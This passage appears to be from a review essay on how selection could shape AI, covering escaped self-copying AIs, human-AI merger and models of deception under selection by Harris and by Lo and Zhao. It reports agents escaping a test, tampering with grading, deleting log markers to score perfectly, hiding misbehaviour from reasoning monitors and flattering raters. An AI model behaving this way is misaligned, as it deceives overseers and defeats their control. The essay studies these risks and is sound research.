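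Even when people control reproduction, they can select for traits they don't want. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug, and suggest that platforms may select AIs that keep users hooked. Boudry thinks calling such AIs selfish is misleading, because the harm comes from companies seeking profit, as it does with cigarettes. That explanation fits some cases well, but in others nobody intends the harmful trait, as when models learned to flatter their raters. Darwin called a similar process in farming "unconscious selection", and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

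Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that tests reveal little about very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders never understood genetics either, and *The Selfish Machine* mentions that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident. But a poisonous potato harms only the few people who eat it, while a company may run millions of copies of the same model.

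Boudry also denies that today's language models really deceive anyone. A moth whose markings fool predators leaves more descendants, so the deception helps spread its genes. A language model in use gets no such benefit, and he thinks it merely continues a story in which deception makes sense. This may be true of a single conversation, but developers keep the models and training methods that score well in tests. If a false impression of safety raises the score, the methods that produced it will spread.

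### What happens if an AI escapes

Both sides would ban the release of AIs that copy themselves in the wild. Boudry even expects some to get loose eventually, through accident or malice, and agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to destroy them would favour those best at surviving, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Three scientists want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Weaker control could still work for a while. If an escaped AI doubles in number every week, defenders can shrink the population by deleting more than half of the copies each week. But if a variant hides better and defenders find only 40 per cent of its copies, it multiplies by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 a week, and a single copy has about 13,000 descendants after a year.

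Boudry doubts that this would end in catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without causing one, and parasites seldom exterminate their hosts. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the others. But the comparison with parasites may be too comforting. A parasite that kills every host dies with them, which limits how destructive it can become. Escaped AIs would need chips and electricity, and for now people have to maintain both. If machines could do that work, the AIs would lose this reason to spare us. Müller and colleagues point out that the AIs would also compete with us for energy and materials.

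According to Müller and colleagues' reply to Boudry, AI systems have copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions, and some have made unauthorised copies by getting past a computer's security. These tests show that one condition for evolution is within reach, but not that evolution is occurring, which would require a lasting population of copies that differ in heritable ways and multiply at different rates. Müller and colleagues also say that evolution did not produce the systems' ability to copy themselves.

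One of Boudry's readers argued that an incident in July 2026 had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents escaped human control for a time, but nobody has reported that they produced a population of competing descendants. The incident suggests that an AI can become dangerous to its developers without generations of natural selection.

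Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for all the conditions together. An assessor would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on things like memories and tools, and modify what it passes on. The assessor would also ask whether anything rewards some versions over others, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. They would also have developers keep records of each system's ancestry, and would forbid systems from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. Assessing each system this way seems more useful than asking whether AI in general is domesticated, because a company's chatbot and a swarm of coding agents could get very different answers.

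### Humans and AI as one individual

In the cases discussed so far, people breed AIs or compete with them. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks the two could instead merge into a single unit of selection. A similar merger happened over a billion years ago, when one microbe began to live inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy. The partners once reproduced separately, but now they live and die together. Biologists call such a change a major evolutionary transition in individuality.

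Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence between people and AI could lead to selection on the pair as a whole. For that to happen, the pair would also have to reproduce. Rainey had already suggested a simple way in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), which was to give each child an AI device whose algorithms come from the parents' devices. Families with a helpful combination of genes and algorithms might then have more children, who would inherit both.

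The obvious difficulty is that natural selection is slow. At 25 years a generation, a combination with a 10 per cent advantage would take about 2,400 years to go from rare to nearly universal, and people seem likely to replace any AI device with a better one before it has passed from parent to child for that long.

Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), describes a faster possibility. Companies vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. If an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and way of making decisions, someone could copy it into a new company. The new company would hire its own staff but closely resemble the old one. An AI chief executive, unlike a human one, could split in two, which would remove one of Yudkowsky's main obstacles to the evolution of corporations. Market competition could then select among whole companies, and Rainey expects that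 these companies would hire, train and keep people who comply with the AI's decisions.

He warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential to the result but no longer in control of it. The mitochondrion's ancestor lost most of its genes and became subordinate to the nucleus, which descends from its partner. Once selection acts on the whole, it makes no difference which partner came first or made the other.

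Rainey calls all this speculative. Such a company would also differ importantly from a cell, because its workers could resign and could have children without its permission. A human–AI pair might also evolve as a unit without thinking as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) separates the question of whether the pair evolves as a unit from whether it thinks as one, and asks what further organisation would make it a single mind.

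### Ending unwanted selection

Boudry and Friederich suggest that evolution might not shape AI even if people lose control of it, because superintelligent AIs would be unlikely to leave their development to a blind and clumsy process when they could plan it themselves. Each AI might plan its successors carefully, a case that mathematicians have started to model, but competition between the AIs would still decide which of them prevailed, as in Sutton's account of succession.

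Nick Bostrom drew the political conclusion in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He announced it on SL4, where Metzger and Yudkowsky had been arguing, and Michael Wilson's reply (2004) quotes him as saying that the essay had been half-written since 2001. Bostrom feared a future of beings that are very good at working and multiplying but have none of the things that make life worth living, perhaps not even consciousness.

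Even a very small advantage in growth could be enough for natural selection to act on designed minds. Suppose that some beings reinvest everything they earn and grow by 10 per cent a year, while others spend a tenth of their earnings on music and friendship and grow by 9 per cent. If the two groups start equally rich, the first will be about 96 times as rich as the second after 500 years, and music will have almost disappeared without either group attacking the other.

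Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits succeed. A tax that cut the first group's growth to 9 per cent would reduce the covariance in the Price equation to zero. The two groups could still compete, but giving up music would no longer be an advantage. One country could not do this alone, because its taxpayers would fall behind those in other countries.

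Bostrom thinks such a policy would require a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, he explains that this need not be a world government or behave like a large bureaucracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. That ability also makes the idea frightening, since a singleton with bad aims would have no rival to stop it.

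A narrower agreement might be enough for some dangers. Countries could agree to forbid AIs that copy themselves without permission, and to inspect the large data centres that such AIs would need, while leaving most other competition alone. The faster a violator's share of resources grows, the sooner countries would have to catch it. A group with one-millionth of the world's wealth that evaded Bostrom's tax would need about 1,500 years to become as rich as everyone else combined. But if escaped AIs started with one-millionth of the world's computing power and doubled their share every week, they would have about half of it in 19 weeks.

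## Mathematical models of evolution among self-designing AIs

Standard mathematical models of natural selection assume that offspring closely resemble their parents and that mutations are undirected. Neither assumption fits AIs that design their own successors, and two models published in 2026 drop both. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) works out which lines of AI would prevail in the long run. Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, calculate how quickly a population could adapt.

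### Where Fisher's theorem breaks down

Fisher's theorem follows from the Price equation if you take fitness itself as the trait. When every copy is faithful,

change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness.

Suppose half the members of a population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. The average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so average fitness should rise by the variance divided by the average, which is 0.5. The fitter type makes up three-quarters of the next generation, which brings the average to 2.5 as predicted. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when the fittest type is the only one left.

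Copying errors add a second term. In living things it is usually negative, since most mutations do harm, and it can decide which type wins. Harris imagines fitness as a landscape in which a population sits on a peak and its offspring scatter around it. The population then multiplies each generation by

height of peak × (2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2),

where *d* is the number of traits and *ν* is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives growth of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times wider gives 0.90. The lower peak wins because so many offspring fall off the narrow one. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

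An AI that redesigns itself could change far more in one generation than any mutation does, so the second term could easily outweigh the first. The second term could also be positive if the AI is good at design, but Fisher's theorem gives no way to predict its sign.

### A tree of designs

Harris replaces the landscape with a branching tree. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a line of AIs will practically never return to a program it has left. Each program has some chance of proposing each possible successor. It also has a fitness, which here means the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. If *y* is the amount of a program now running, *f* is its fitness and *Q* is its chance of proposing a particular successor, the next generation will contain

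*Q* × *f* × *y*

of that successor. People control *f*, which makes this a breeder scenario, but they don't control *Q*, because a program's proposals depend on how it works.

Fitness need not rise in this set-up. If every program proposes a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever. It would be odd for a clever AI to do this, although a worse design might be a necessary step towards a much better one.

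Four designs are enough to show why this matters. Design A has a fitness of 3, but its only successor, A′, has a fitness of 1. Design B has a fitness of 1, and its successor B′ has a fitness of 2. A′ and B′ then just propose copies of themselves. If people start with one unit of A and one of B, the numbers go like this:

| Generation | A's line | B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
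| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 84% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99% |

Anyone who compared A with B directly would have kept A and thrown away the better line.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. If a program has *Z*(*s*) descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is the value that *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows. It is the factor by which the program's line multiplies in an average generation, so it is 1 for A and 2 for B. (In some trees growth swings between ever longer fast and slow periods and never settles, and Harris then uses an upper and a lower exponent.)

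A lineage exponent can fall from parent to child but can't rise, because the parent's descendants include all of the child's. When every exponent exists, any line whose exponent drops below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. This can happen even to the line of a program fitter than the original. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, its two children have 1.5 and 0.5, and each later step up or down is half the size of the one before. A step up followed by a step down gives a program with a fitness of 1.25. Its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while programs reached only by steps up approach 2, so its line's share of the population becomes negligible.

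Coding agents that edit their own code show a similar pattern. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) examined family trees of such agents on two benchmarks. Earlier systems chose which agents to modify mainly by each agent's own test score, but their selection measures correlated only weakly, at 0.27 to 0.44, with the best score among an agent's descendants. Pooling the results of an agent's whole line raised the correlations to between 0.51 and 0.87. Choosing parents by these pooled results produced a final agent that solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench problems, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, in less than half the computing time. Noisy test scores probably explain some of the weakness in the earlier correlations, so these results don't show how often a truly worse agent founds a better line.

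### When fitness does reach its maximum

Harris proves that if two conditions hold, average fitness approaches the highest value that the original program's descendants can reach, and nearly all the programs end up close to it. The first condition is that fitness has an upper limit. The second is that every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies.

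Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and *η* is 0.1. Eventually some program has a fitness above 1.9, and from then on its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 every generation. The unlocked population multiplies by at most 1.8, because each program has at most 2 offspring on average and a tenth of them are locked. Locked copies of programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less also multiply more slowly.

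A weaker condition drops locking and requires every program to have a chance of at least *η* of producing a child as fit as itself. This only stops the long-run average (strictly, the geometric mean) from falling below *η* times the maximum, or 0.2 in this example. Fitness might then go up and down forever.

Locking is a sensible precaution, like keeping the last working version of a program, but eventually nearly the whole population consists of locked copies that design nothing new. The theorem does not specify when this will happen. The highest reachable fitness is also limited to that of the best design this family of AIs would ever propose, which may be far below the best possible.

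The limit on fitness also matters, because without one a new program could be so successful that it swamped all earlier programs, even if almost 90 per cent of its offspring were useless. This could happen repeatedly. Harris therefore suggests that limiting reproduction might help, which people could do by capping the computing power that any design receives.

High fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. If a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and can't be infinitely bad, average usefulness settles at the level associated with the highest fitness. But a good average doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single bad program could cause one, and if one program in a million is bad, a billion running programs include a thousand bad ones.

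### Why deception would spread

Suppose people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get, and that an AI can raise its allocation either by being able or by deceiving the people who judge it, intentionally or not. Harris models this by adding the two:

fitness = fitness from ability + fitness from deception.

If the two traits pass to successors independently and the locking conditions hold, selection pushes both to their highest reachable values. For example, if ability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 3, the highest fitness is 13, which requires the maximum of both. Once average fitness reaches 12.9, deception must contribute at least 2.9 on average, because ability can't contribute more than 10.

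The assumption that deception and ability are independent is important, though. If each unit of fitness gained by deception reduced ability by two units, honest programs would be the fittest and deception would disappear. Careful auditing might create this trade-off, since a deceptive AI would have to spend effort on hiding. Nobody knows whether the loss of ability would be large enough, and a more capable AI may find it easier to hide.

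Harris proposes allocating computing power by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. If no person's opinion affects reproduction, AIs gain nothing by deceiving people. Harris accepts that they could still score well without doing the job properly.

Even an objective test can be incomplete. If it measures a program's speed but not its security, selection will favour shortcuts that make the program faster but less secure, however carefully speed is measured. Many things people want from AI, such as honest advice, have no well-defined test.

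Agents can also game automatic tests. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the test for made-up tool use relied on markers in a log. Lo and Zhao describe how an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the problem, so the score was objective but misleading. A companion paper, Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), reports that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in also tried to fool or tamper with their grading system. Objective criteria would probably reduce selection for flattering or misleading human judges, but people would still need to check what the criteria miss.

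### How far behaviour is from the optimum

Lo and Zhao start from a much simpler world than Harris's. In each generation, every individual chooses action *a* or *b*. With probability *p*, the environment rewards *a*, so each individual that chose *a* leaves *m* copies of itself and the others leave none. Otherwise, it rewards *b* in the same way.

Suppose a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*. The lineage multiplies by *mf* when *a* succeeds and by *m*(1 − *f*) when *b* does. Long-run growth is highest when *f* equals *p*, the probability that *a* succeeds. If *a* succeeds 60 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the lineage should choose it. If every member chose the action that succeeds more often, the lineage would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

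Lo and Zhao call the growth lost by any other choice growth regret:

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure in information theory of how badly one set stands in for another. If *p* is 0.6 but only 40 per cent choose *a*, then

*R* = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081.

A regret of 0.081 reduces the lineage's growth by about 8 per cent in a typical generation. After 100 generations, a lineage that started at the same size but had the best behaviour would typically be about 3,300 times as large. Smaller errors have a much smaller effect. At 50 per cent, halfway to the optimum, the regret is only 0.020.

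### Three speeds of adaptation

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment suddenly changes, so that *p* goes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, while everyone else still behaves in the old way. The population can adapt by any of three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What happens each generation | Long-run fall in regret per generation | Generations to remove 99% of regret |
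|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better-adapted lineage grows faster, but nobody's behaviour changes | 15% | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The others also learn, closing a tenth of the gap, and their offspring inherit this | 19% | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, an agent also tries a variant of its behaviour | 56% | 6.2 |

The Darwinian population takes so long mainly because the right behaviour starts out so rare. Making it ten times rarer at the start adds about 28 generations, and if nobody has it the population never adapts, since the model leaves out mutation. The other two mechanisms don't have this problem because everyone can improve.

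Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian in the long run only if learning is good enough. If learning closes a fraction *λ* of the gap each generation, the condition is

*λ* > 1 − e^(−*R*),

where *R* is the regret just after the change. Here this means that learning has to close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap. If it closes only 1 per cent, removing 99 per cent of the regret takes 223 generations, longer than with no learning at all. The slow learners become just good enough for selection to stop weeding them out. Learning can slow evolution in the Baldwin effect for much the same reason.

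Agent-directed adaptation is always faster than Lamarckian adaptation in this model, partly because of the model's assumptions. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and some maximum *ρ*, so no variant makes things worse. An outside evaluator then reliably picks the best one. Real attempts at self-improvement are much less dependable. The research system AIDE², for example, discarded most of its rewrites.

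### What more attempts are worth

An agent that tries more variants adapts faster, but with diminishing returns. If a single attempt can close the whole gap (*ρ* = 1), the gain from search with *n* variants is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

The total is 1 for one variant, 2.9 for ten and 9.8 for 10,000, about the number of agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. So 10,000 simultaneous attempts gain less than ten times as much as one. The returns are worse on harder problems. If no attempt can close more than half of the gap, even an unlimited number of variants gains at most about 2.3 times as much as one. Using five variants instead of one cuts the time in the table from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and using ten cuts it only to 3.9.

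Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on the resources they use. Suppose each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning. To adapt with the fewest resources, the agent should then try nine variants per generation when one attempt can close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half, and three when it can close at most a fifth. If one attempt can close only half of one per cent, the agent should not search at all. An agent short of resources should therefore search less on harder problems, though many people would do the opposite. An agent that cares only about speed and can test its variants in parallel should try as many as it can run.

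### Reaching the wrong target faster

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what good behaviour is. Lo and Zhao also analyse the case where the evaluator has the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as quickly as it would the right one, and trying more variants still speeds its progress. Its measured performance keeps improving, but its true regret never disappears.

Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6, the agent starts at 0.4 and the evaluator wrongly gives its highest score to 0.7. With the settings in the table, the agent passes 0.6 after about three generations, so at first its real performance improves along with its score. It then continues towards 0.7, and its true regret rises from nearly zero to about 0.023. Someone who compared the evaluator's scores with real performance early on would have found that they agreed well, and might have stopped checking.

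Natural selection can eventually correct the error because reproduction in this model depends on what actually works, not on the evaluator. The lineage that already behaves correctly slowly takes over. In the example, the population's true regret eventually halves about every 15 generations, while the regret that the evaluator measures halves in less than one generation. If the evaluator's target had been 0.61, the true regret would take about 1,650 generations to halve, but an error that small would also do little harm.

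This correction works only if some lineage already has the right behaviour and real failures reduce reproduction. If all AI companies used the same flawed test, there might be no such lineage. In Harris's model, fitness depends only on people's decisions about computing power, so nothing corrects a mistake in their criteria. In both models, selection and search optimise for whatever criterion is in force, but Lo and Zhao's separates the evaluator from the environment. How far that separation holds for real AI depends on whether a system that fails its users loses its funding.

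### When people and AIs respond to each other

In the two main models, AIs don't react to one another. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, coalitions, and competition in which one line adjusts to another's strategy. Its tree also can't represent AIs that combine parts of two lines, as the agents of Liu and colleagues can. Lo and Zhao keep the agent's learning ability, the number of variants and the evaluator fixed from one generation to the next. Their agents therefore improve themselves but don't get better at doing so, which leaves out the feedback behind the idea of an intelligence explosion.

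Neither model includes competition among developers. This is a serious gap, because Harris's remedy requires people to choose a criterion and stick to it, which may be difficult under the competitive pressure Hendrycks describes.

In the companion paper, Lo and Zhao add one kind of response, in which people choose which AIs to restore after a failure. Some AIs give up part of their own growth to help people, while others put everything into copying themselves. Copies of the same AI share weights and data centres, so they can all fail at once. If people prefer to restore the AIs that helped them, being helpful works like insurance, and selection can favour it even though it slows the AIs' growth. The insurance loses its value if people can't tell which AIs were helpful, if the AIs can repair themselves, or if there are too many AIs for people to support. People may also stop checking which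 AIs were helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

Even if selection favours AIs that give people some help, that help may not be enough for people to survive. If AI's influence has no limit as it grows more abundant relative to people, and each selfish AI does twice as much harm as a helpful one does good, more than two-thirds of AIs have to be helpful for people to survive. In 1,000 simulated histories that differed only by chance, AI became helpful enough for the human population to keep growing in 52 per cent. In one of the histories that went well, AI systems failed five times early on, which gave people time to build up their capacity to restore them. In one that went badly, they failed only once. These figures come from assumed parameters and are not forecasts.

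The companion paper also considers what happens when people limit the reproduction of AIs they judge to be selfish. A weak penalty doesn't deter selfishness, but when evaluation is imperfect, a very strong one can give AIs more to gain from appearing helpful or evading control than from being helpful. As evidence that this can happen, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

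### How to test the models

Researchers could test parts of both models with existing self-modifying coding agents. The archive of Zhang and colleagues records which agent produced which and how each one scored, providing the kind of family tree that Harris's theory requires. But a lineage exponent describes outcomes over an unlimited number of generations, and runs so far have lasted around a hundred rounds or fewer. Researchers can compare which lines did better within a run, as Wang and colleagues did, but can only guess which would eventually win.

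The effect of locking is easier to study. An archive that keeps every working agent has a similar effect, because a good design stays available even if its successors are worse. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an experiment with runs with and without an archive, and runs in which agents can or can't change the procedure that makes improvements. Differences between such runs would help show whether preserving old designs matters as much as Harris's theorem suggests, and whether Lo and Zhao leave out much by keeping the process of improvement fixed.

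To test the result about deception, researchers could breed two sets of lineages from the same agent, selecting one set by human ratings and the other by automatic tests. Auditors would then check both sets for deception, using tests that had played no part in selection. Harris's model implies that agents selected by ratings should become better at misleading people. If they didn't, deception may reduce ability more than the model assumes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proposes a related experiment on language models. It found that what small neural networks learn depends on both the training target and how much experience the network retains.

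Lo and Zhao's predictions about search would be easier to check. A team could give agents an incomplete test, keep a fuller one hidden, and vary the number of variants in each round. If the model is right, more variants should raise the visible score faster, but with diminishing returns. When the incomplete test rewards real improvement at first and overshooting later, the hidden score should peak and then fall, with the peak coming sooner when there are more variants.
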